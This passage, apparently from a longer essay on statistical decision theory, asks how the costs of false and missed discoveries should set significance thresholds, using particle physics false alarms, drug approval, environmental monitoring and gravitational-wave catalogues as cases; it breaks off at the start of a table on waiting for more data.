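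Costs don't explain all of the difference between the two standards. In a search over many masses, a false bump can appear at any of them, but a particle has only one mass, so at most one exclusion can be wrong. Scepticism that the particle exists also contributes. Suppose a false discovery is 20 times as bad as a missed one, and a wrong exclusion is 20 times as bad as a failure to exclude. With an expected signal of 5 and a 1% prior, the physicist should claim a discovery above 4.02 sigma and exclude H1 below 2.82 sigma. She would then make a false discovery in about 3 of every 100,000 experiments without a particle, but a wrong exclusion in about 1.5% of experiments with one. These error rates differ by a factor of 500 even though the two cost ratios are the same.

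## Why is it hard to put a cost on a false claim or a missed discovery?

The cost ratios implied by the five-sigma rule range from well below 1 to hundreds of thousands. To judge which ratio is reasonable, a physicist would have to know the costs of a false claim and a missed discovery. Physicists have made both errors, and the aftermath of the best-known cases gives some idea of these costs.

### Four false alarms

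The bump at 750 GeV that Fowlie reanalysed appeared in December 2015, when ATLAS and CMS presented their first data from collisions at 13 TeV. Both had found more photon pairs near that mass than expected. In *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016), ATLAS gave its excess a local significance of 3.9 sigma but a global significance of only 2.1 sigma. Neither collaboration claimed a discovery, but theorists immediately began proposing explanations. The theorist Adam Falkowski, in *After the hangover* (2016), puts their output at 500 papers. He recalls that the combined local significance reached 4.4 sigma, that photon pairs are easy to measure, and that it was trivial to write down a model that fitted.

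In 2016 CMS collected about four times as much data and found no excess near 750 GeV (*Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV*, 2016). ATLAS found none either. *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump* (Commissariat, 2016) describes the announcement that August, less than eight months after the bump appeared. Most physicists attributed the bump to a chance fluctuation. *True measurements… false discoveries*, a seminar on mistaken claims, adds that the ATLAS and CMS excesses never really matched, and that the main change was in the calibration of the energy measurement. The collider was going to collect the 2016 data anyway, so the correction cost almost nothing extra, and the main loss was the theorists' time.

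OPERA, an experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, timed neutrinos sent 730 km through the Earth from CERN. In September 2011 the collaboration announced that they had arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, a six-sigma effect. The team repeated the measurement with shorter pulses and got the same answer, because an optical fibre carrying the time signal was loose in both runs. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) corrected for this and a smaller clock error. It gave a difference of 6.5 nanoseconds, with statistical and systematic errors of 7 to 8 nanoseconds each, so the neutrinos' speed was consistent with that of light.

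*A Theory of Ambulance Chasing* (Backović, 2016) reports that the error in OPERA's faster-than-light neutrino claim took about 190 days to come out. ("Ambulance chasing" is physicists' name for the rush of papers after a surprising result.) Backović counted papers citing the claim, and he fitted a curve that gives a total of about 240 by then. Other teams at Gran Sasso also checked the result, and CERN provided special beam runs. Scientific American's *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down* reports that OPERA's spokesman and another of its leaders resigned after no-confidence votes that won a majority but not the two-thirds needed to remove them.

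BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, observed the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. In March 2014 its team announced that it had detected a pattern in the light's polarisation at more than five sigma, and interpreted it as a trace of gravitational waves from the universe's first moments. The pattern was real, but the team had underestimated how much of it came from dust in our own galaxy. A joint analysis with the Planck satellite's team confirmed this about 320 days later. By then, more than 800 papers had cited the claim, according to Backović's curves.

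It is harder to say when the pentaquark claim was corrected, or how much work it had used up, because physicists stopped believing in the particle gradually. A pentaquark is made of five quarks instead of the usual two or three. In 2004 the H1 collaboration in Hamburg reported one at a mass of 3.1 GeV, with a significance of 6.2 sigma, but later searches did not confirm it (Dorigo, 2016, *Extraordinary Claims*). One of O'Hagan's respondents described another pentaquark claim, at 5.6 sigma, that had to be retracted. Physicists he had talked to blamed "rookie mistakes".

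Dorigo lists 14 claims and anomalies. All four with a significance of about six sigma were false, while the six true ones had only three or five sigma. He chose the cases to make a point, so the list doesn't show how often six-sigma results are wrong. But the true ones were all effects that the Standard Model predicted, such as the top quark and the Higgs boson, and most of the false ones were surprises.

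### The particle Lederman missed

Missed discoveries are harder to find in the record. The best-known one in particle physics is Leon Lederman's. In 1968 his group at Brookhaven measured pairs of muons produced by a proton beam. The number of pairs fell steadily with mass, except for a broad shoulder above about 3 GeV. The thick steel used to filter out other particles blurred the masses too much to show a sharp peak, and the group did not claim a new particle. In November 1974 two other teams found the J/psi particle at 3.1 GeV, and their leaders shared the Nobel Prize two years later. Physicists then understood that the J/psi had caused the shoulder. Its discovery also persuaded many of them that quarks were real, so the six-year delay mattered to the whole field.

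In 1976 Lederman made the opposite mistake. His group, now at Fermilab, reported a cluster of electron pairs near 6 GeV, with 12 events where it expected about 4. The group calculated that chance would produce such a cluster somewhere between 5.5 and 10 GeV less than 2% of the time, which is only about two sigma. The group named the new particle the upsilon, but it did not exist, and colleagues renamed it the "Oops-Leon". That November the group saw a three-sigma peak at 9.5 GeV. Dorigo writes that they waited for more data, and in 1977 they announced a real particle, which is now called the upsilon.

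The false claim caused Lederman some embarrassment and probably made his group more careful, while the miss meant losing one of the most important discoveries of the century. For him, at least, B seems to have been larger than A, contrary to what Lyons expects. But two episodes in one career don't settle the ratio of B to A for anyone else.

### What the error does to a career

Economists have measured some of these private costs in biology, where there are many more cases to compare. In *Scooped!*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2025) studied teams working out the shapes of proteins. These teams deposit each structure in a shared databank, which normally keeps it confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore find pairs of teams that had finished the same structure independently, and compare the winner with the team it had beaten. The beaten team was about 2.5% less likely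 to publish and 18% less likely to appear in a top journal, and it received about 20% fewer citations. Scientists in the field whom Hill and Stein surveyed expected being beaten to do more harm than it did.

The closest measurement of the cost of a false claim comes from retractions. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) compared biomedical researchers who had retracted a paper with similar researchers who had not. After a retraction, citations to the author's earlier, unretracted papers fell by about 10% relative to the comparison group. The drop was larger for eminent scientists than for others if the retraction involved misconduct, but not if it followed an honest mistake.

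Both results are in citations, so we can try to form a cost ratio from them, ignoring citations to the retracted paper itself. Suppose a scientist has 30 earlier papers, each of which would otherwise receive as many future citations as a new one. A 10% loss on all of them equals the citations of three papers, while being beaten loses a fifth of one paper's citations, so the ratio is 15. A beginner with two earlier papers would lose a fifth of a paper's citations either way, so the ratio is 1. If the same percentages held for both scientists, the one with 30 papers would have much more reason to be cautious about making a claim.

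Neither study closely resembles a search for a new particle. Every protein has a shape, so there is always something to find and no H0 to the contrary, and a team that is beaten to publication has usually still made the discovery, only later. The protein study measures the loss of credit, which is one part of B. Physicists also tend to correct a mistaken claim with a new paper or a revised version, as OPERA did, instead of retracting it. In a collaboration, hundreds or thousands of authors share both the blame and the credit.

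### Who bears the cost?

An error that does very little harm to the scientist who makes it can still do a lot of harm to others. In *Retractions*, Azoulay and colleagues (2015) followed papers on subjects close to those of more than 1,100 retracted articles. Citations to these papers fell by 5% to 10%, although most of their authors had done nothing wrong.

The 750 GeV bump did ATLAS and CMS little harm. Falkowski says that they had played it down and that theorists were the ones who had to explain themselves. Even so, many theorists may have gained more than they lost. Backović believes scientific interest is the main motive for joining such a rush to publish, but adds that careers in particle physics depend heavily on citation counts, which a timely paper can improve. For theorists who benefit like this, the cost of taking a false signal seriously could be close to zero or even negative.

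Funders and the public may bear costs too. A commenter on Falkowski's post warned that researchers in other fields could use the episode against particle physics when competing for funding. OPERA's members also disagreed about how their leaders had publicly presented the result. One member, Stanco, told Physics World that the collaboration had a duty to be more careful with its language in front of the media. According to the same report, 55% of the collaboration had voted against the spokesman, so a large minority presumably judged his conduct, or its cost, differently.

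Dorigo, writing for Science 2.0, argues that physicists would never knowingly announce a false particle, because others would soon disprove it and ruin their reputations. This deterrent depends on somebody repeating the experiment. If exposure would cost a team 100 units but the chance that anyone will check is 30%, the team's expected cost is 30. The same lack of checking raises the cost to the field, because the error goes on misleading people.

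A collaboration choosing a single value for A would therefore have to decide whose losses to include and then get its members to agree. One physicist told O'Hagan that most of his colleagues dislike using personal probabilities in a paper with thousands of signatories. They would presumably dislike using personal costs at least as much.

### Adding up different kinds of loss

A and B must be in the same unit, but these losses don't have a common one. If each of the 500 papers on the 750 GeV bump took two people a month, the total was 1,000 person-months, or about 83 person-years, which a funder could convert into salaries. It's much less clear how to put a price on the resignations at OPERA or six more years without the J/psi. People in some fields have priced comparable losses to make particular decisions, but a search for a new particle has no patients to treat or goods to sell.

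Even the 83 person-years may not be a loss. Falkowski thought a smaller share of the 500 papers was probably useless than is usual for ordinary topics, and said he had learned a lot from them. One commenter replied that science would have lost nothing if theorists had waited half a year for the new data. Another pointed out that the shortage of neutrinos from the Sun also inspired more than 500 papers, when the evidence was weaker than it was for the bump. Some of those papers noted that one explanation could be tested with neutrinos from nuclear reactors about 100 km away. KamLAND, an experiment in Japan, did the test, and the explanation turned out to be right.

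Even if everyone agreed to count the full 83 person-years as the cost of a false claim, the physicist would still have to decide how many person-years it is worth to learn about a real particle one year sooner. The cost ratio is about 10 if she chooses 8 person-years, and about 1,000 if she chooses one person-month. A rough ratio was enough to avoid the worst thresholds in the earlier example, but physicists have not agreed on even a rough value for a year's earlier discovery.

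### How long does the error last?

Much of the harm from a false claim accumulates until someone corrects it. For three of the cases, we can estimate how fast papers appeared:

| Claim | Days to correction | Papers by then | Papers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPERA neutrinos | 190 | about 240 | 1.3 |
| BICEP2 | 320 | about 830 | 2.6 |
| 750 GeV bump | 234 | about 500 | 2.1 |

The OPERA and BICEP2 numbers come from Backović's fitted curves and include some papers that cited the claim in passing. The last number is Falkowski's round figure, and CERN's *ICHEP 2016* (2016) gives only "400+". The rates differ by a factor of about two, so how long a claim takes to be corrected matters roughly as much as how much interest it attracts.

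When physicists are deciding whether to make a claim, it is hard to predict how much time others will spend following it up. In 1979 an experiment reported single quarks, which nobody had seen outside larger particles. Lyons says that Luis Alvarez noticed that the raw results needed large corrections and suggested that the team analyse its future data blind, without knowing how its choices affected the answer. The team published nothing more on the subject, so the error probably did little lasting damage. In 1995 the CDF experiment recorded a single collision that produced two electrons, two photons and a large amount of missing energy. The estimated background was so low that the collision counted as a six-sigma effect. Dorigo says that an entire institution was drawn into searching for similar events for 10 years, and theorists wrote dozens of papers. Neither CDF's next run nor the rival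 experiment D0 found another one.

The cost of a missed discovery also depends on time, because somebody else will often find the phenomenon later. In December 2011 ATLAS and CMS each had more than three sigma for a Higgs boson at the same mass. They waited for five sigma, which delayed the announcement by about six months. The cost to the field, B, was whatever physicists could have done with the news in those months. If only one of the experiments had found the particle, the field would have lost little, but the other experiment would have lost its share of the credit. A delay can be much longer if the accelerator closes, as LEP did in 2000.

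Estimates of A and B from history also suffer from selection bias. A false claim leaves a paper, a correction and often a scandal. Physicists recognise a miss only if they later find the phenomenon and then notice it in the old data. We know about Lederman's shoulder because two other teams found the J/psi. Unrecognised misses are absent from the record, and they could be the most damaging because the delay has not ended. Estimates based on famous cases therefore probably understate the total damage from missed discoveries.

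### The wording and the importance of the claim

Physicists can reduce the cost of being wrong by making a weaker claim. The H1 collaboration put "Evidence" in the title of its pentaquark paper despite having more than six sigma, and Dorigo calls this wise. Lyons notes that when ATLAS and CMS first detected collisions that produced four top quarks, both wrote "observation" rather than "discovery" because the Standard Model had predicted the process. He would use "confirmation" for the production of pairs of Higgs bosons. Each of these words has its own costs A and B, so physicists need a separate cost ratio for each.

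But cautious wording protects reputations better than it protects other people's time. OPERA's paper called its result an "anomaly", and CERN's spokesman invited other physicists to scrutinise it, yet it made headlines around the world. ATLAS and CMS did not claim a discovery at 750 GeV. They even refrained from combining their preliminary data, although according to *True measurements… false discoveries* this would have brought the result close to the discovery level. Theorists still wrote hundreds of papers about it. The cost matrix counts this as a correct decision with a cost of zero, because H0 was true and nobody rejected it. The theorists' time was the cost of publishing the data, whether or not the collaborations used the word "discovery".

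The importance of the effect also matters, but it is not obvious in which direction. Lyons included impact on science as a factor in his table of suggested thresholds for different searches. In Dorigo's modified version, single top quark production, which has low impact, needs three sigma, while supersymmetry, a far-reaching extension of the Standard Model, needs seven. The four-sigma gap does not depend on impact alone, because supersymmetry would also be more surprising and physicists search for it in far more places.

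Impact by itself may not justify a higher threshold. A false claim of supersymmetry would mislead more people than a false claim about single top quarks, but missing supersymmetry if it exists would also be a greater loss. If an effect is 10 times as important and both A and B are 10 times as large, the cost ratio stays the same, and so does the threshold. Importance raises the threshold only if the harm from a false claim grows faster than the value of a true one. That may well be the case for a laboratory worried about headlines, but the value of a true discovery may grow faster for a theorist hoping for a first clue beyond the Standard Model, which Falkowski says the field had sought for 30 years.

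### A race between two teams

The costs also depend on what rivals do. Suppose two teams are looking for the same particle with separate detectors. As in the earlier example, the particle has a prior probability of 1%, and each team's measurement averages 5 if the particle exists and 0 otherwise. A false claim costs a team 100 units. A team that keeps quiet when the particle is real loses 1 unit because it has to wait a year for more data. A team with no rival has a cost ratio of 100 and should claim a discovery above 4.34 sigma.

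Now suppose that a team also loses 20 units of credit if it keeps quiet about a real particle and its rival claims it that year. If q is the probability that the rival will do so, the cost of a miss is

B = 1 + 20q

A rival using the 4.34-sigma threshold would find a real particle 75% of the time. This raises B from 1 to about 16, so the cost ratio falls from 100 to 6.3 and the first team's best threshold drops to 3.79 sigma. The rival reasons the same way and lowers its threshold too, which makes it more likely to claim first and raises B for the first team again. The thresholds stop falling when both teams use 3.75 sigma, because neither can then reduce its expected cost by changing its own threshold. A team will then announce a particle when it is only 84% sure the particle exists, whereas without a rival it would have needed to be 99% sure.

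The credit doesn't count as a cost to the field, because one team gains what the other loses. Suppose the field loses 100 units if either team makes a false discovery, and 1 unit if both miss a real particle. The table compares three thresholds, assuming that both teams use the same one:

| Threshold (sigma) | Why a team would choose it | Chance of a false discovery if there is no particle | Chance that both miss a real particle | Expected cost to the field |
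|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | It fears losing the race | 1 in 5,700 | 1.1% | 0.0174 |
| 4.34 | It ignores its rival | 1 in 70,000 | 6.5% | 0.0021 |
| 4.56 | It minimises the cost to the field | 1 in 200,000 | 11% | 0.0016 |

The threshold that minimizes the expected cost to the field is even higher than the one a team with no rival would set, because two teams have two chances of a false discovery and each may find a particle that the other misses. Competition leads the teams to lower their thresholds instead, which makes the expected cost to the field about 11 times its minimum.

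The size of this effect depends on how much credit is at stake. If losing the race cost 2 units instead of 20, the teams would settle at 4.15 sigma. Hill and Stein's survey suggests that scientists overestimate this loss, and if so, they will claim discoveries too early even for their own good. A rival can also discourage false claims by exposing them. But even if exposure doubled the cost of a false claim to 200 units, the teams would settle at only 3.90 sigma.

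A shared standard can remove much of the incentive to hurry. If journals and colleagues give no credit for a discovery below five sigma, a team gains little by claiming one at 3.75 sigma and need not fear that its rival will do so. CDF and D0 competed for about a decade to detect single top quarks. According to Dorigo, they waited to claim a discovery until 2009, when both had clear five-sigma effects.

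The standard does not stop teams from cutting short their checks on the apparatus. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein returned to the protein databank, which includes objective measures of each structure's quality. The structures that looked most promising beforehand attracted more competition, and teams finished them faster and to a lower quality. The pattern was weaker among groups whose jobs depended less on publishing first. OPERA's result was already well above five sigma when the collaboration announced it. According to *True measurements… false discoveries*, some physicists conjecture that OPERA hurried partly because of rumours that a competing American team was about to publish.

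## Where have the costs been put in numbers, and what thresholds followed?

Particle physicists have not agreed on numbers for the cost of a false discovery or a missed one. People who approve drugs, monitor wildlife or search for colliding black holes face similar choices, and some have put numbers on the costs. The resulting thresholds are often, but not always, much looser than the customary ones.

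### Drug approval

In a drug trial, H0 is that the drug does not work and H1 is that it does. Approving a useless drug is a false discovery, with cost A, and rejecting an effective drug is a missed discovery, with cost B. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally expects a one-sided alpha of 2.5%, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated which alpha would do patients the least harm.

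They took both costs from a 2010 study of the burden of disease in the United States, which rates ill health from 0 (none) to 1 (death). Mild anaemia, for example, is rated 0.005, and terminal cancer without medication 0.519. For B, they used the severity of the disease, which is the year's deaths plus the years lived with disability, divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. For A, they applied the same formula to the adverse effects of medical treatment in general. This gave 0.07, which they used for every drug. They assumed each drug had an even chance of working.

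Montazerhodjat and Lo looked for the combination of trial size and threshold with the lowest expected cost. Trial size matters because each extra patient may receive a harmful and useless drug, and a longer trial delays an effective drug for everyone else. The table shows five of their 25 diseases, and its last column applies the threshold A/(A + B) to their costs.

| Disease | Severity (B) | Patients per arm | Best alpha | Power | Chance of working needed for approval |
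|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 98.8% | 9% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 13% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% | 98.5% | 21% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% | 98.4% | 37% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 98.2% | 58% |

The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives thresholds of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

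Suppose companies test 100 drugs for pancreatic cancer, half of which work, in trials with 1,027 patients per arm. With an alpha of 27.9%, the FDA would approve about 14 useless drugs and reject fewer than one effective drug. With the customary alpha of 2.5%, it would approve one or two useless drugs but reject nine or ten effective ones. Each wrong rejection costs about 10 times as much as a wrong approval, so the expected cost is about five times as high with an alpha of 2.5%.

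The threshold for prostate cancer is strict mainly because the trial is large enough, with 2,414 patients per arm, to make both errors rare. The two costs are nearly equal, and at that trial size the best alpha would be 1.5% even if they were exactly equal.

### Objections to the drug calculation

The value of B is questionable because Montazerhodjat and Lo set it to the whole burden of the disease, as if an effective drug would remove all of it. Yet the effective drug in their model improves the average patient's result by only one eighth of a standard deviation. If such a drug removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, B would be 0.071, almost the same as A. For a trial of the same size, the best alpha would then be about 8%, which is still looser than the usual 2.5%, but an alpha of 27.9% would do more harm than 2.5%.

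Using the same A for every drug is also crude, because many cancer drugs are far more toxic than the average treatment. If a drug's side effects were five times as harmful as assumed, the best alpha for pancreatic cancer would fall to about 12% for a trial of the same size. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that earlier trials of a drug would give a better estimate of its A.

The prior matters as much as the costs. If a drug for pancreatic cancer has a 60% chance of working instead of 50%, the best alpha rises to 51.2%. The drug would then pass if patients taking it did only about as well as those taking a placebo. Alpha rises this much because the best trial also shrinks, to about 690 patients per arm by their formula. If the trial stayed at 1,027 per arm, alpha would rise only to about 33%.

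Patients, doctors and drug companies would also choose different costs. Someone dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about side effects than a company that could face lawsuits. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that an advisory board of patients, doctors, executives and others should propose the costs, while FDA officials keep the final decision.

### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA has since acknowledged that a trial could use costs in this way. Its *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a non-binding draft, discusses how to choose the posterior probability of benefit that a trial must reach to succeed. A company can choose this threshold to keep alpha at a customary level, usually 2.5%. The company and the FDA can also interpret the posterior directly, for example by judging whether a 2% chance that the drug is useless is small enough.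 Or the company can choose the threshold that minimises expected loss, counting the harm from approving an ineffective drug and from not approving an effective one.

Viele (2026), in *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026*, doubts that anyone can interpret the posterior directly without also weighing benefits and risks. The decision rule supports this doubt, because requiring a 98% chance of benefit minimises expected cost only if approving a useless drug is 49 times as bad as rejecting an effective one. Anyone who calls the remaining 2% chance of no benefit "small enough" has therefore made a judgement about costs.

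The guidance gives no values for the losses. Witold (2026), in *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, welcomes the passage on expected loss but points out that it is a single general paragraph, and doubts that anyone could confidently build a trial around it. Viele, who designs trials at a consultancy, considers the calculation easy once everyone has agreed on the prior and the losses. Reaching that agreement is hard because the FDA would have to treat competing companies alike, even though its experts may hold different beliefs, and keep to an agreement when reviewers change. A trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide provides some precedent, as it used a utility function that combined efficacy, safety and weight loss.

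The industry trade group BIO has asked the FDA to clarify when it will still insist on the customary significance level (alpha), according to RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods*.

Yang, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *On the Calibration of Bayesian Success Criteria and Operating Characteristics*, expect regulators to limit the error rates even if a company derives its threshold from losses. They examine two probabilities that a regulator could limit, the chance that an approved drug is ineffective and the chance that a rejected one is effective. With an even prior, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer in the table means that 22% of approved drugs would be ineffective and 1.7% of rejected ones would be effective. A regulator can use these figures to check the assumed losses, because one who can't accept the 22% doesn't really believe that a wrong rejection is 10 times as bad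 as a wrong approval.

### Environmental monitoring

Conservation managers who count a population each year face a similar choice between H0, that the population is stable, and H1, that it is declining. They waste money on a recovery programme if they respond to a false alarm, and may lose the population if they miss a decline.

Field and colleagues (2004) expressed these costs in money in *Minimizing the Cost of Environmental Management Decisions by Optimizing Statistical Thresholds*. They added up the costs of monitoring and management for an economically valuable koala population and looked for the alpha with the lowest total. The usual alpha of 0.05 had an expected cost over $5 million higher than the best decision. For a population this valuable, they found no benefit in guarding against false alarms, so managers should go straight to recovery. They reached the same conclusion in most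 cases where a species was worth much more than its recovery would cost.

A test can be useless if the data are too imprecise. Suppose a decline has an even chance of being real, a needless recovery programme costs 1 unit, and a missed decline costs 10. The surveys are so imprecise that a real decline would produce an average signal of only one sigma. With an alpha of 0.05, managers would miss 74% of real declines, and the expected cost would be 3.7 units. If they always started the recovery programme, the expected cost would be 0.5. The best test would start the programme unless the signal was below −1.8 sigma, which corresponds to an alpha of 0.96, and would reduce the expected cost only to 0.495. If the surveys cost more than 0.005 units, managers would do better to skip them and spend the money on recovery.

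In *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, Mudge and colleagues (2012) offered a method for researchers who cannot put numbers on the costs of the two errors. The researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter, then finds the alpha that minimises the average of alpha and beta for that effect. This treats the errors as equally costly and the hypotheses as equally probable, but the researcher can use other weights if they are known. For example, a study with an alpha of 2.5% and a power of 80% has a beta of 20%, so its average error rate is 11%. Raising alpha to 8% lowers beta to 8%, which brings the average down to 8%.

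In psychology, *Justify Your Alpha* (Maier and Lakens, 2022) describes two ways to replace the fixed 0.05 threshold. Researchers can minimise or balance the two error rates, weighted by the costs of the errors and the prior probabilities of the hypotheses, or they can lower alpha as the sample grows, which avoids the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. In an earlier guest post on Lakens's blog, Nicholas Coles rated a false positive 9 out of 10 for badness and a miss 7 out of 10. With these ratings, a small effect and 100 people in each of two groups, the best alpha was about 0.18. With 200 people in each group, it was 0.14.

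Coles assigned the two ratings for illustration and did not measure any losses. He also left out the prior probabilities, as a reader pointed out, and so in effect assumed even odds. If only 10% of the effects that psychologists test were real, the best alpha for the smaller study would fall from 0.18 to below 0.005. That is stricter than the 0.005 limit that 72 researchers had proposed for claims of new effects, and that Coles thought too rigid to apply everywhere.

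### Gravitational-wave candidates

The LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA observatories look for gravitational waves from pairs of black holes or neutron stars that spiral together and merge. Noise in the detectors can look like a weak signal. For each candidate signal, H0 is that it came from noise and H1 is that it came from a merger.

Astronomers can calculate the probability of H1 because they have many candidates. A search algorithm compares the data with predicted waveforms and gives each candidate a score, x. To learn how often noise produces each score, analysts shift the data from one detector in time by more than a wave would take to travel between the sites. Any match that remains must be a coincidence. They add simulated signals to the data to learn which scores real mergers produce. The probability of astrophysical origin, written p_astro, is then

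p_astro = R1 f1(x) / [R1 f1(x) + R0 f0(x)]

R1 and R0 are the rates of real signals and noise events, and f1(x) and f0(x) are the probability densities of their scores. If a year of data is expected to contain seven mergers and three noise events with scores close to x, p_astro is 70%. This is Bayes's theorem, with R0/R1 as the prior odds against a real signal and f1(x)/f0(x) as the likelihood ratio. Analysts estimate R1 from the candidates, so the prior comes largely from data, as it did in Barlow's beam of pions and kaons.

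The newest catalogue, *GWTC-5.0* (2026), includes a candidate if at least one search algorithm gives it a p_astro of 0.5 or more and a separate check of the data does not rule it out. It adds 161 candidates, mostly from a run from April 2024 to January 2025, for a total of 390. A threshold of one half implies that including a noise event is exactly as bad as leaving out a real merger. Of ten candidates with a p_astro of 0.6, six should be mergers and four should be noise events, so including them all makes four errors and leaving them all out makes six.

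The rule for including candidates matches equal costs only approximately, because it is somewhat looser than a single posterior threshold of 0.5. If one algorithm gives a candidate a probability of 55% and another gives it 10%, the candidate qualifies, even though a combined estimate might be below 50%.

Equal costs make sense for a catalogue that other scientists will analyse. The introduction to *GWTC-5.0* describes companion studies of the population of merging objects and of the expansion of the universe. In such studies, a noise event adds some contamination and a missed merger loses some information. Researchers who need a purer sample can choose a stricter threshold.

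The observatories use a looser standard for public alerts, which they send within minutes so astronomers can look for light from the merger. In the fourth observing run, they sent low-significance alerts for candidates with false-alarm rates of up to two a day. Over the 297 days the new part of the catalogue covers, noise at that rate would produce up to about 590 alerts, nearly four for every candidate in the catalogue.

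A false alert may waste half an hour of an astronomer's telescope time, while a missed neutron-star merger may lose her a rare chance to watch the explosion fade. If the miss is 99 times as bad, she should point the telescope whenever the chance of a real merger is above 1%. An astronomer with a larger and busier telescope can use a higher threshold. The observatories issuing the alerts don't have to choose one cost ratio for everyone, because each alert includes the estimated probability that the source is noise.

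### Many decisions of the same kind

Repetition makes these decisions easier, mainly because it can reveal the base rate, the proportion of cases in which H1 is true. Bayesian multiple testing treats the hypotheses in a large set of tests as a mixture of true and false ones and estimates the proportion of each from the results.

Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 compounds with an alpha of 5% and a power of 80%, and 125 give a positive result. It would expect 50 positives if none of the compounds worked and 800 if all of them did. The 125 positives are one tenth of the way from 50 to 800, so the laboratory can estimate, without having to guess the prior, that about 10% of the compounds work.

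About 80 of the 125 positives, or 64%, should be real, but the probability varies widely between compounds. If the measurements are normally distributed, a compound that barely passes the 5% threshold, at 1.64 sigma, has a 23% chance of working, while one at four sigma has a 99% chance. If false positives and misses have equal costs, the laboratory should accept each compound whose posterior probability of working is above one half, which here means a result above 2.13 sigma. It would then expect 51 errors (15 false positives and 36 misses), compared with 65 (45 false positives and 20 misses) at the 5% threshold.

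Many scientists instead limit the false discovery rate, the proportion of claims that are false. In the example, the 5% threshold gives a false discovery rate of 36%, and the threshold based on equal costs gives about 19%. But a list with a low overall rate can still include weak claims. If 99 claims are almost certain, adding one with a 5% chance of being true raises the rate to only about 1%. Adding it would make sense only if a miss were at least 19 times as bad as a false claim.

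Costs are also easier to see across many decisions. A regulator that decides on hundreds of drugs can estimate how many patients each policy would harm, whereas the cost of one decision depends heavily on luck. If the regulator later learns that some approved drugs do not work, it can correct its estimates. It usually learns much less about the drugs it rejected, because few patients take them.

### How base rates limit reliability

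A low base rate can make most positive results false even if nobody makes a mistake. In *The Certainty Bound*, Pollanen (2026) calculates how reliable a statistically significant result can be when readers know only that it was significant. The odds that such a result is real equal the prior odds in favour of H1 multiplied by the ratio of power to alpha, which Pollanen calls leverage.

With a power of 80% and an alpha of 5%, the leverage is 16. More data can raise the power to 100% at most, so the leverage can never exceed 20 unless alpha falls. This limits the proportion of significant results that can be real:

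| Proportion of tested hypotheses that are true | Highest possible proportion of significant results that are real, at an alpha of 5% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 30% | 90% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |

If 1% of the hypotheses are true, making 95% of significant results real requires a leverage of 1,881. This is 19 × 99, the same product the decision rule gives when a false discovery is 19 times as bad as a missed one and the prior odds are 99 to 1 against. Geneticists who scan the whole genome for links to a disease test huge numbers of hypotheses, nearly all false. They use an alpha of 5 in 100 million. At 80% power, 95% of their significant results would be real even if only one hypothesis in 840,000 were true.

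Pollanen's limit applies only when a test reduces the data to "significant" or "not significant". The laboratory could give the compound at four sigma a 99% chance of working, despite a base rate of 10%, because it used the measured value and not just the fact that the compound passed. Researchers who keep the full likelihood ratio can therefore be much more certain about their strongest results than the table implies.

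The base rate also has to come from comparable cases. Pollanen considers a field in which half the hypotheses have a 2% chance of being true and the other half 18%. With a leverage of 16, a significant result is real 25% of the time in the first half and 78% in the second. Across the whole field, 64% of significant results are real, the same as if every hypothesis had a 10% chance of being true, but that figure is a poor estimate for a result from either half. Pollanen instead averages 25% and 78% to get 51%, and concludes that mixing the two halves makes the field less reliable. But the two halves should not be weighted equally, because the more promising one produces almost three times as many significant results.

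The same caution applies to drugs. Pollanen suggests that about 30% of the hypotheses tested in clinical trials after encouraging earlier results may be true, not the 50% that Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed. If so, with an alpha of 27.9%, 40% of approved drugs for pancreatic cancer would be useless, instead of 22%. With the same costs and trial size, the alpha that minimizes expected cost would then be stricter, about 19%.

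### A search that happens once

Gravitational-wave astronomers were once in the same position as the physicist with her photon pairs. When LIGO recorded its first signal in September 2015, nobody had detected a merger of two black holes or knew how often such mergers happened. The collaborations announced the discovery with a significance of more than 5.1 sigma. A new candidate can now enter the catalogue even if it has a 50% chance of being noise, because hundreds of earlier candidates have shown how common mergers are and one false entry among 390 does little harm.

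The search for a new particle does not become a repeated decision in this way. Physicists can collect thousands more examples of the particle once they have established that it exists, but by then they have already decided whether to claim the discovery. Earlier searches for other particles give only a rough idea of the base rate. If 300 comparable searches had all found nothing, the base rate would probably be below 1%, but it could be one in 200 or one in a million. In the worked example, with a cost ratio of 100, lowering the prior from 1% to one in a million would raise the best threshold from 4.34 to 6.18 sigma.

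It is also unclear which searches are comparable. The Higgs boson was a missing part of a successful theory, while most searches are for particles that may not exist. A physicist who counted both kinds together would have the same problem as a reader who applied Pollanen's 64% to every result. She can still choose the action with the lower expected cost, but she has to supply the prior herself, and her colleagues have almost no way to check it from a single search.

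## What changes when one can wait for more data?

A physicist who isn't sure enough to claim a discovery can often keep taking data. So far, the cost matrix has counted this as a missed discovery if the particle is real, even though she may find it next year. To separate waiting from giving up, we can add a third action, with a cost c that she pays whether or not the particle exists:

| | H0 true | H1 true |
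|---|---|---|
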